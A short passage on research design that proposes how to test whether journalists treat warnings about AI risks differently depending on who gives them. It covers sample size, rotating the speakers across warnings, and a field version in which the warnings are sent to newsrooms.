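Journalists are much harder to recruit. Bottesini and colleagues took three months to find 181. Divided among four speakers, that would leave about 45 in each group, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Each journalist could instead read four warnings about AI, on topics such as loss of control, engineered viruses, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, each from a different speaker. Rotating the speakers across journalists would pair every warning with every speaker equally often.

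The journalists should then choose one warning to pursue and one person to interview, as they would at work, instead of rating all four. A more realistic version would send the warning to newsrooms that had agreed months earlier to take part in an unspecified study. The researchers could then count how many ran a story, and record whom they quoted and whether they mentioned that the writer had no degree.
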